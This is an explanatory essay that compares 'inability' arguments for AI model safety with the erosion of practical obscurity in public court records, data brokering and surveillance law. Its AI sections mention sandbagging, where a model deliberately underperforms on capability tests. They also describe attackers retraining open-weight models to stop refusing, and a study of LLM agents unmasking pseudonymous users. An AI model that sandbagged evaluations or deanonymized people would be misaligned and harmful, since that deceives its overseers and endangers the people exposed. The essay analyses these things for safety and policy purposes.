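# Arguing that an AI model is safe because it cannot do harm, and what privacy law shows about such arguments

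## What an inability argument is and what privacy law has to do with it

An inability argument is the claim that an AI model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a particular harm, even with no safeguards in place. Developers use such arguments when deciding whether to release a model, mostly for severe harms such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Privacy law once relied on something similar. For decades, sensitive details in public records stayed more or less private because finding them took effort, a protection lawyers call practical obscurity. That protection weakened when the records went online.

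Anyone may ask to read an ordinary court file, but Bailey and Burkell (2017) observe that most people will not bother to go to the court office. In Minnesota, paper files sat behind courthouse counters and seeing one took a visit or a fee, according to *When Minnesota's court files went digital, privacy got lost*, an opinion piece in the Star Tribune. The state began putting the files online in phases, with some documents available from March 2021. The files contain names (including those of spouses and children), addresses, judgments and sometimes a person's employer and salary. A committee of the US federal judiciary favoured giving the public the same information online as at the courthouse. But according to a U.S. Courts document, the committee found it ironic that the outdated system, which required a trip, may have given litigants, witnesses and jurors more privacy.

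The AI case dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, publishing its parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the model, OpenAI conceded that determined attackers could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. To test this risk, OpenAI staff trained a private version to comply with unsafe requests and to do better at biology and hacking. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this version fell short of the capability level OpenAI calls "High". No model that OpenAI tested completed any of five simulated network attacks, with or without hints. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that their results contributed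 to the decision to release the model.

Strangers were allowed to read the court file, and nobody supervises how a downloaded model is used, so in both cases safety depends on something being hard to do. An act can be hard because of friction or because of a hard limit. Friction is cost, time, skill or tedium that discourages an act without making it impossible. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *practical obscurity* lists travel, the passage of time and the limits of indexing as typical examples for records. A hard limit is a barrier that more money, time or attempts of the kind available will not overcome. Only friction protected the court file. It's less obvious which kind of barrier the tests of gpt-oss found, and the argument that the model is safe depends heavily on the answer.

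### Safety cases, tests and thresholds

A developer who wants others to accept that a model cannot do something needs to present the claim in a form they can check. The usual format is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, the evidence includes test reports, and the scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use.

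The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. They look for defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would make a step of the case fail. For gpt-oss, a defeater might be cheap software that lets the same model complete one of the simulated attacks. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence about how well safety cases work, and that critics think they give false assurance.

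Most of the evidence for an inability argument comes from capability evaluations, which test whether and how reliably a model can do a given task. Directly testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon would be dangerous, so evaluators use safe proxy tasks instead. They choose these tasks so that a model that fails them should also fail at the real harm. Evaluators also have to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

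A developer decides what to do with test results by comparing them with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said that inability no longer suffices and safeguards are needed. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology in words. Wallace and colleagues explain that to reach it, a model must give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. A test score has to stand in for this definition. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI asked models to find the errors in laboratory procedures that scientists had written and then deliberately altered to include mistakes. Twelve experts with PhDs took the same test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. Every model scored below that. A model's safety margin is the distance between its measured ability and the level thought dangerous.

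These thresholds affect releases. The Next Web reported that OpenAI released a specialised hacking model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, after rating it High but below the next level, "Critical", while the release of another model, Astra, stalled because the company could not rule Critical out. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber only to users who had passed identity checks and accepted monitoring, so it relied only partly on the model's inability to do harm. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its own conditions for future releases in December 2026, including restrictions on opening model weights.

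### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that a model is safe, one of which is inability. It illustrates them with the question of why a robber won't steal a diamond.

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. (The robber is an infant.)
- Control: the system might cause the harm if left alone, but monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent it. (The robber is in jail.)
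- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but consistently behaves as its developers intend. (The robber does not steal.)
- Deference: an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges that the system is safe. (The head of the security company vouches for the diamond.)

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as models grew more powerful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses a shorter version of the scheme, a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment, in which alignment is close to trustworthiness.

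Developers turned to inability arguments first, partly because they were plausible. In early 2024, Clymer and colleagues could describe the models of the day as utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe in any setting they might end up in. If a model really can't cause harm, it also doesn't matter whether the model or its user has bad goals. And developers could test for inability with existing methods, whereas showing that a capable model is trustworthy would probably take fundamental research advances. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, points out in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down.

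Releasing a model's weights rules out most alternatives to an inability argument. The developer no longer controls the model, and its good behaviour lasts only until someone retrains it. Apart from inability, the developer can still compare the model with those already in circulation. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* uses this comparison to defend the release of the company's Inkling models. The company removed the models' refusals, tested them, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models pose. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss alongside its inability argument. The two claims are different, because a model can be quite dangerous and still add little risk if similar models are already available.

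Few open-weight releases get this much scrutiny. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

Inability arguments get weaker as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate capability testing as strong on practicality and on the confidence it can give, but weak on scalability, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills too. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence should start falling before a model reaches the threshold, since near that point it matters much more whether the tests measure the right skill, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model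 is sandbagging. Past the threshold, a control argument still needs an inability claim, namely that the model can't get around the controls.

### What "cannot" means

"The model cannot do it" has at least three meanings, and they offer very different amounts of protection.

The claim that a model cannot do harm may mean that it has a hard limit, so that it would fail whatever resources someone used. Good examples of hard limits are scarce. OpenAI noted that gpt-oss works only with text, which inherently limits its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing things. That looks like a hard limit for the model alone, but less like one if the user can have a second model describe the pictures.

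The claim that a model cannot do harm may mean that it cannot do so within a given budget. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Their results are evidence of what that attacker could do, but much weaker evidence of what a government with a hundred times the money could do, or the same attacker once computing gets cheaper. Access to the court file also depends on a budget, in this case an afternoon and a copying fee.

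The claim that a model cannot do something may mean only that the model didn't do it when tested. Cognitive scientists call an underlying capacity *competence* and its use on a particular occasion *performance*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Similarly, a model may fail because it can't produce the required answer format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the competence. OpenAI described its results on hacking tests as likely lower bounds, because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially.

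Some simple probability shows how far apart these meanings can be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks by the chance that a given model solves them under a fixed computing budget. At one end, the chance is so close to zero that success is a statistical impossibility; at the other, the model solves the task reliably; in between lies a band where results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Suppose a task falls in that band and the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

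$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$, a tester who makes 12 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who makes 5,000 has a better than 99% chance of getting one, though the attacker also needs some way to recognise it. A small test can miss even a much more capable model. One that succeeds a tenth of the time has about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. A model that never succeeded in testing may therefore still succeed for someone who keeps trying.

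A definition of capability that isn't just a test score helps clarify which meaning an inability argument needs. One workable definition is that a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions (prompt, tools, sampling method and so on) under which it reliably succeeds when its output is a genuine attempt at the task. The attempt must be genuine because a model that refuses to write malicious code hasn't shown that it is unable to write it. The phrase "some set of conditions" matters even more. An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions that works, but showing that it lacks the capability requires arguing that no such conditions exist after trying only a few.

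Nobody can check every possible condition, and most decisions don't require it. A release decision requires a bounded claim that no actor of a stated kind, with a stated budget and over a stated period, could get the model to succeed often enough to matter. How often that is depends on the harm. A coding assistant that succeeded once in a thousand tries would be useless, but the same rate might be enough for an attacker who only has to break in once. For open weights, the claim also has to cover retrained versions, since the attacker chooses which version to run. This is "cannot within a budget". The tests are evidence for it, and hard limits, where they exist, make it easier to defend.

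Paper court files gave people similar protection, except that nobody had stated how much effort it could withstand or was checking whether it still held. A casual snoop would not spend a day at a courthouse to learn a neighbour's salary. Then looking became almost effortless, while the contents of the files stayed the same. A published model's parameters also stay the same while the tools, computing power and know-how around it keep improving. That raises two questions for anyone making or judging an inability argument. What does the history of public records imply about safety claims that rest on difficulty? And how should people monitor such a claim so that they find out it is no longer true before someone takes advantage of it?

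## How effort protected public records and digitization removed the effort

The U.S. Supreme Court used the term "practical obscurity" in 1989, in a case about one man's criminal history. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists' legal rights, had asked the FBI for its files on four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission had identified the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI refused, and the journalists sued in 1979, according to the committee's *Out of Sight, Out of Bounds*. The FBI released the files on three of the Medicos after they died. The case about the fourth, Charles, was *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, and it took ten years to reach a final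 ruling.

The journalists relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which obliges federal agencies to give records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to invade someone's privacy without good reason. The journalists asked only for entries that were already matters of public record, and an appeals court had agreed that Medico's privacy interest in such entries was minimal at best. The Supreme Court had to decide whether people can have a privacy interest in facts that anyone may look up.

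It decided that they can, because looking them up would take effort. The FBI kept criminal histories, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. Local, state and federal police supplied the entries, which covered arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment. Court files usually documented the same events. But Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, saw "a vast difference" between what a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country might find and a computerised summary in a single place. The government had spent money compiling and indexing the files, which to Stevens showed that the information was not otherwise freely available. He reasoned that if it had been, nobody would have needed FOIA to get it. He also pointed out that 47 states substantially restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the events in them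 were public.

The Court weighed this interest against the public's interest in disclosure, which it defined narrowly. Stevens wrote that FOIA exists to let people see what the government does, and that Medico's arrests would reveal nothing about how the congressman behaved or how the Defense Department awarded contracts. The Court then held, as a general rule, that releasing law enforcement records about a private citizen to an outsider is an unwarranted invasion of privacy when the request seeks no information about the agency itself. Justice Harry Blackmun accepted the outcome but objected that the rule could hide a congressional candidate's five-year-old conviction for tax fraud. This was an early form of the objection that obscurity can shield people in government.

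The ruling interpreted a statute that binds only federal agencies, so it covered much less than its language about privacy might suggest. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee* advised those agencies on how to apply it. Courthouse clerks did not have to change anything. The correspondent could still have obtained arrest information at local courthouses, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* notes. The ruling also did not stop private companies from building their own compilations. *Digitizing and Disclosing Personal Data* (Lageson, Webster and Sandoval, 2021) explains that once a government agency has made a criminal record available, others may legally republish it. The Court had protected the FBI's compiled file, but the scattered original records were protected only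 by the effort it took to find them.

### What a search cost on paper

That work meant travelling to the right building, searching for the right file, copying it and combining it with files from elsewhere. Combining records was especially laborious. As late as 2001, LLRX's *Navigating the Maze of Criminal Records Retrieval* counted thousands of separate criminal indexes kept by counties, parishes, townships and cities, and a nationwide search required going through each of them.

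Some businesses paid for the work anyway. In a letter to a background-check company, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, described how the company's searchers, some of them part-time truck drivers, went to local courthouses, read the files and sent abstracts or copies to headquarters. The company then put together a report. So someone willing to pay could always get information from paper records. An employer filling a sensitive post might think a report worth the money, even if a curious neighbour wouldn't.

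### The federal courts go online

Electronic access first removed the need to travel to the courthouse. In September 1988 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, authorised an experiment in electronic public access wherever a court could run it "at nominal cost", according to a press release reprinted in beSpacific's *PACER System 20 Years Old*. A dozen courts signed up for the pilot of PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), which users dialled into by modem. In 1990 Congress told the Conference to set reasonable fees and spend the money on information technology. The first price was $1 a minute, which fell to 60 cents by 1996, according to the Federal Judiciary's chronology of the programme.

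Searching was still awkward, because users had to look for a case one jurisdiction at a time and many non-lawyers did not know which jurisdiction to try. *Is Open Access Equal Access?* recounts that the courts' administrative office began building a national index in 1995 to solve this problem and launched it in 1997. *Privacy, Accountability, and the Cooperating Defendant* (Morrison, 2009) describes how anyone could by then search criminal cases in every federal district court by the defendant's name. This may have been the most important step, because courts file their papers by case, and a reader used to need to know roughly which case to ask for. With a name search, a stranger who knew only a person's name could find that person's federal cases across the country. Those results included much of what the journalists had wanted from the FBI, but not state cases or arrests that never led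 to federal charges.

Electronic filing then put the documents themselves online. In 1998 the judiciary began developing a system that let courts keep complete case files in electronic form, and it moved PACER to the web. PACER had mostly offered docket sheets, which list the events in a case, but now users could also open petitions, motions and orders. The courts needed the system to receive and process documents, and public access came with it. In 2002 Congress made online access to federal court records mandatory, and Lageson and colleagues report that state courts across the country followed. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC 2017) has consistently advised courts to write their access policies before they adopt electronic filing, because the public inevitably wants to see the files once they are electronic.

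The price of copying a single page is the one cost that hardly fell. PACER's first web price was 7 cents a page, compared with an earlier 10 cents, and printing a page at a courthouse terminal in 2004 cost 10 cents. The PACER fee rose to 8 cents in 2005 and 10 cents in 2012. It will reach 12 cents in January 2027, an increase that U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026) attributes to the cost of a more secure case management system. Without adjusting for inflation, a page will then cost more online than it did to print at the courthouse in 2004.

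PACER charges 10 cents a page, but it currently charges nothing to anyone who runs up $30 or less in a quarter, which is the price of 300 pages. The limit will rise to $40 in January. In 2006 the Judicial Conference set a fee of $26 per name for asking PACER's staff to search the records, while users who searched for themselves paid 8 cents per page of results. A neighbour who wants to read one person's federal court file can now do it from home, probably for free, in less time than it would have taken to drive to the courthouse.

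People who had testified against their associates had particular reason to worry. Morrison studied cooperating defendants, who plead guilty and help prosecutors in return for a lighter sentence. A website called Whosarat.com kept thousands of profiles of cooperators and informants, and users could support an accusation by linking to a plea agreement from the court file. In December 2006 the Department of Justice asked the Judicial Conference to remove all plea agreements from PACER, but the press, the public and defence lawyers fiercely resisted. Morrison leaves open whether online access led to more retaliation. Its effect on prosecutors was clearer. In some districts they began sealing part of every plea agreement, or writing the agreements in standard language that revealed little about the bargain, so the public files there became less informative even as they became easier to get.

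### What the files contained

*Privacy and Court Records* (Ardia and Klinefelter, 2015) offers some evidence that the problem did not come from courts collecting more sensitive information in the computer age. Ardia and Klinefelter coded a stratified random sample of 504 briefs and appendices, filed with the North Carolina Supreme Court between 1984 and 2000, for 140 types of sensitive information in thirteen categories. They found no overall trend in how often such information appeared across the seventeen years. Details such as the names of witnesses and crime victims were pervasive and appeared in all types of cases. Criminal cases contained disproportionately more sensitive information than civil or juvenile ones, and death penalty cases contained by far the most.

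The sample comes from one state's highest court and ends before most courts went online, so it can't show what an ordinary trial court's website exposes today. But if the files contained much the same information in 2000 as in 1984, the growth in exposure that followed is due more to easier access than to more revealing files, at least for records of this kind.

Ardia and Klinefelter also found that most documents contained little sensitive material, while a handful contained a great deal. Someone looking through paper files at random would rarely have come across that handful, but software can check every document in a collection. In 2008 Public.Resource.Org, which campaigns for free access to government documents, carried out a preliminary audit of publicly accessible documents from 32 federal district courts. It found 1,669 that contained Social Security numbers and other personal information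 (Ambrogi, 2008, *Court Documents Rife with Private Data*). This count alone doesn't show how common such documents were. But anyone with an account could get the Social Security numbers, and each one could help a thief impersonate its owner.

State criminal records are a much larger source of exposure. Lageson and colleagues examined the personal details displayed on 200 websites run by police, criminal courts, prisons and criminal record repositories in each state, and used administrative data to estimate how many people were affected. They estimate that every year these agencies post 4.5 million mug shots and the records of more than ten million arrests and 14.7 million criminal proceedings online, free of charge. About 12.5 million people with a felony conviction have a record on the internet. The disclosures often include a full name, date of birth, home address and physical description,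 and many concern people who have not been convicted.

These figures measure exposure. For evidence of harm, Lageson and colleagues cite other research linking criminal records to difficulty finding work and housing and staying close to family. They also note that when a court dismisses a case or expunges a record, the copies already on other websites don't change. Many official records are incomplete even before they are copied. In a government survey they cite, only 31 states could report that at least 60% of their records included the final outcome of the case. An employer who finds an arrest online may therefore never learn that the charges were dropped.

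### Bulk copying and data brokers

PACER's fees still make copying the whole federal collection expensive, though they don't discourage the neighbour who wants one record. At 10 cents a page, a million pages cost up to $100,000. A single document costs at most $3, but the PACER price list sets no maximum for searches. PACER collects about $147 million a year while the vast majority of individual users pay nothing, so most of the money must come from heavy users.

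State and local agencies often resist less. Lageson and colleagues describe agencies selling criminal records in bulk to data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal information. Other companies run software that copies records from government websites page by page. The agencies publish records for reasons that include transparency, public safety and a belief that publicity deters crime, while the companies treat the records as goods to sell. LexisNexis, which sells legal and personal information, sponsored a 2013 conference on privacy and access to court records. It told participants that it hoped to discuss how courts and companies could work together on "information products that benefit society", and said it restricted sensitive data to legitimate customers and lawful uses (LexisNexis, 2013).

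Once a company has copied the records, combining them takes little effort. Background checks no longer require a truck driver in every county, because the company can search its own database and sell the results repeatedly. BackgroundChecks.com advertised 650 million criminal records when Lageson and colleagues looked. Data Diver claimed over two billion records on nearly 500 million individuals from more than 1,400 jurisdictions. Since 500 million is well over the population of the United States, the database presumably counts many people more than once. These numbers are marketing claims, and Lageson and colleagues warn that such collections include incorrect, outdated and duplicate entries. Even allowing for heavy duplication, private companies had assembled the kind of searchable national compilation that Stevens considered very different from scattered files. They built it from sources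 that the 1989 ruling left open, and the ruling did not apply to private companies.

*Brokering Safety* (Sharma, Kadri and Adler, 2026) describes how data brokers combine property deeds, voter rolls, marriage licences and court filings with data from apps, online shops and social media. Many also use FOIA to obtain government records. A finished profile may list a person's address, phone number, relatives and workplace. Tracking someone down used to require hiring a private investigator, getting a court order or waiting for public records to update. An abuser can now buy a detailed report for as little as a few dollars.

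*Brokering Safety* opens with a woman it calls Ella. In college, she tried to end a relationship with a man called Nick. He began turning up at her school and workplace, then came to her home to threaten her, and later arrived with a weapon and almost killed her. She fought for a restraining order. She stopped using the internet, moved to another city, and changed her name, phone number and career, but he kept finding her. He also made threatening calls to her parents. When she searched for her name, she found herself listed on Whitepages, Spokeo and similar sites. She spent hundreds of hours trying to get the listings removed, which she compared to playing whack-a-mole.

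Ella's experience shows how much someone may depend on being hard to find, but it doesn't establish how Nick found her. She told Sharma and colleagues that she wasn't sure how he had got her parents' details. They attribute the danger to data brokers, but they are also arguing for a law that would let victims remove themselves from every broker's files with one request. Ella's account is better evidence that people who want to stay obscure now have to do much of the work that once fell to whoever was looking for them. Each broker has its own removal process, and there may be hundreds of brokers. Removal can take months, and the information often reappears, so a victim has to keep checking.

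There is more direct evidence of attackers using these services. Vance Boelter was charged with shooting two Minnesota legislators and their spouses in June 2025. Police found a semiautomatic rifle and a handwritten list of eleven people-search websites in his car. According to *Brokered Violence* (Adler, Kadri and Sharma, 2025), he had noted which sites gave the most detailed reports at the lowest price, and had collected home addresses and the names of family members for less than the price of a tank of petrol. Someone that determined might have found the addresses another way, but the list shows that he was looking for the cheapest way and had many sellers to choose from.

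### AI agents and pseudonymous accounts

Data brokers work mostly with information that already has a name attached. People who post online under a pseudonym had more protection, because a stranger would first have to work out who they were. Their posts often contained clues, such as remarks about a job, a city or a hobby, but following these up took a skilled investigator hours, so few people were worth the effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had made this work easy. They also call the old protection practical obscurity, and conclude that it no longer holds.

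Lermen and colleagues' first experiment used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a description of each person, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify them. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases, so about 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers did not publish the agent or its exact instructions, to avoid helping anyone misuse the technique.

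A second experiment tested how well AI and an older method could match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, again with direct identifiers removed. The older method adapted a well-known technique that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. When 99% of a method's answers had to be correct, the older method found 0.1% of the true matches and the best AI method found 45.1%. The older technique was at a disadvantage because it was designed for tables of ratings and here had to work from lists of cities, employers and programming languages. But most of what people write online isn't in tables either, and that had been part of their protection.

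The sample overstates the risk to most users, because people who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page probably don't care much about staying anonymous and may reveal more in their posts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the 67% doesn't estimate the share of all such users who could be unmasked. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply better to ordinary profiles, since a careful attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about them.

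Results varied in the paper's other tests. When the researchers split Reddit users' comments between different film forums and tried to match the halves, recall at 99% precision rose only from 0% to 2.8%. Nearly half of those users had mentioned only one film in common across the two halves. At a looser standard of 90% precision, the AI method matched 3.1% of the users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. How exposed people are evidently depends a lot on how much they have written.

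Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic, an AI developer, had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves and say the true number is uncertain. This test avoids the bias of the Hacker News sample, but scientists describing their own published work are unusually easy to trace.

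Being among more candidates protects a person less than one might expect. In the LinkedIn test, at 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would still be about 45% with a million, assuming the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested.

Lermen and colleagues stress that their models used the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but made them much easier to follow up. Investigators had previously kept such work for high-value targets. Most pseudonymous users had been safe because nobody was going to spend several hours on them, but the agent did comparable work in minutes.

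## How courts and legislators replaced the lost protection

Unmasking a pseudonymous writer used to take hours, and reading a stranger's court file used to take a trip, though no law required either. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls such protections structural privacy rights. As Bankston and Soltani explain in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Surden argues that physical and technological barriers make some conduct difficult or expensive, occasionally impossibly so, and that this restrains people much as a legal ban would. Because these protections aren't written into any statute, a new technology can end them without a vote or a hearing. Surden calls a sudden loss of this kind a "rights-shift" and advises policymakers to replace the lost practical barrier with a legal one.

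Courts and legislators have replaced the lost protection in places. They and the publishers of legal records have also deliberately restored some of the old friction in accessing records. Some people recommend a third approach, accepting the exposure and changing its consequences for people.

### Putting friction back

When Congress required online access to federal court records in a 2002 statute, it also told the Supreme Court to write privacy rules for them. Under Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force since December 2007, people who file documents must leave out most of any Social Security or bank account number, give only the year of a birth date, and use initials for children. The rule also limits remote access to immigration cases and appeals over Social Security benefits. Anyone can read those files in full on a courthouse computer, but people not involved in the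 case can see only the docket and the court's decisions remotely. The need to visit a courthouse therefore still protects these files, but now by design. Redaction is less dependable because it relies on whoever files the document.

The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, advised courts to publish judgments online but keep them out of search engines. By 2017, courts, tribunals and legal publishers had followed this kind of advice for more than a decade (Lachance and Chisling, *When are public documents too public?*, 2017). Their websites include requests that search engines not list the pages. Anyone can still search for a name on a court's site, so the policy barely hinders lawyers and reporters, but it keeps someone casually looking up a new neighbour on a search engine from coming across the neighbour's divorce.

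The instructions work only if people choose to follow them, and Sebastian Radulescu, who ran the website Globe24h.com from Romania, did not. Canada's Federal Court described what happened in *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017). In late 2012 CanLII, a free legal database, noticed someone downloading its decisions in bulk through a Romanian internet provider, and blocked all the provider's customers. In July 2013 Globe24h.com began republishing Canadian decisions in a form that Google could list, so a search for a person's name could bring up their bankruptcy or health problems. One complaint concerned an immigration case about an HIV-positive woman whose husband had sponsored her.

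Radulescu charged people to remove their details. He first advertised removal within 72 hours for 19 euros, later offered a 12-hour service for 120 euros, and at one point asked 200 euros to take down a whole decision. Free removal took 180 days at first, and later required a letter to Romania with a copy of an identity document. Some people paid and then found another version of the same decision still on the site, and he wanted another fee to remove it.

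The applicant, A.T., had found the decision in his labour dispute through Google in June 2014 and feared that employers would too. He understood that a Canadian site would go on publishing the decision, and objected only to how easily people could now find it. Justice Richard Mosley ruled in his favour. Canada's privacy statute for businesses exempts the use of public court records only if the use relates directly to the reason the information is in the record, and Radulescu's did not. Mosley ordered Radulescu to take down the decisions containing personal information and pay A.T. $5,000 in damages.

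Mosley doubted that anyone could enforce the order, because Radulescu and his server were in Romania. He thought it might help A.T. pursue the matter there and might persuade search engines to drop the links, though Google's policy did not guarantee removal. People had regained obscurity this way before. In *Google Spain* (2014), the European Union's highest court held that people can sometimes require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name, even if the linked page stays online. The Federal Court listed that decision among foreign rulings with international effects.

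The Canadian policy shows how this kind of friction tends to fail. It worked for years against millions of casual searchers, until one man with a downloading program undid it for a large body of decisions at once. Casual searchers could then find those decisions with no more skill or determination than they had before.

### Legal rules in place of the cost

Police surveillance offers the clearest examples of a legal rule replacing the protection that high costs used to provide. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. If courts count a technique as a search, officers usually have to persuade a magistrate to issue a warrant before using it. They then need some time and a good reason to use the technique, even if it has become cheap.

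The case law on tracking goes back to 1983, as Justice Elena Kagan recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). That year, the Court held that police had not carried out a search when they used a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. It reasoned that anyone could have watched the car on public roads. But it added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen ever became possible.

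By 2012 police could track a car by satellite without following it. In *United States v. Jones*, decided that January, officers had attached a GPS device to a suspected drug dealer's Jeep. *The Drug Dealer, the Narc, and the Very Tiny Constable* recounts that all nine justices agreed this was a search but disagreed about why. Five relied on the officers' physical trespass on the vehicle. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, reasoned that technology had removed a practical limit on surveillance. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching a car constantly for four weeks would once have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. People could therefore reasonably expect that it wouldn't happen to them. Justice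 Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined the trespass opinion, also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices held that view.

Orin Kerr, another legal scholar, argues along similar lines that courts adjust Fourth Amendment rules to restore an earlier balance of power. They tighten the rules when a new tool strengthens the police and loosen them when one helps criminals. Judges can use the balance from any time before the technology changed, not just the eighteenth century. The theory predicts which way courts will move but not how far. Bankston and Soltani note that Kerr himself complained that nobody had explained how to apply the *Jones* concurrences to other cases.

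The Court extended the protection to phones in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police investigating a series of robberies had conducted a search when they ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records. Such records were cheap to consult, and they also let police trace a person's movements from before he became a suspect. Police could not have done that by following people, whatever their budget. The Court left open whether police could look at less than seven days of records without a warrant.

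The *Chatrie* case began when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Google had received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

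On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search, even though they had obtained only two hours of Chatrie's movements and he had turned on the tracking feature himself. Google's records placed a phone within about 20 metres and could do so 720 times a day. The phone company's records in *Carpenter* had averaged 101 locations a day, each accurate only to an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer could tail Chatrie for two hours without that being a search. Kagan answered that the police could pick those two hours, with hindsight, from a database of everybody's movements.

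This protection has large gaps. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it was invalid, and pointed out that officers had first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. The ruling will probably not help Chatrie. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that lower courts will admit the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

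By the time of the ruling, Google had already moved the location records onto users' phones, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. Many other apps still collect location data; NC Criminal Law gives Starbucks as an example. State courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to ask a search company who searched for certain words, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Courts have not yet settled whether using AI to analyse street video also counts as a search; *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that it should. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so none of these rulings stops a stalker from buying a report from a data broker.

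### A tenfold fall in cost

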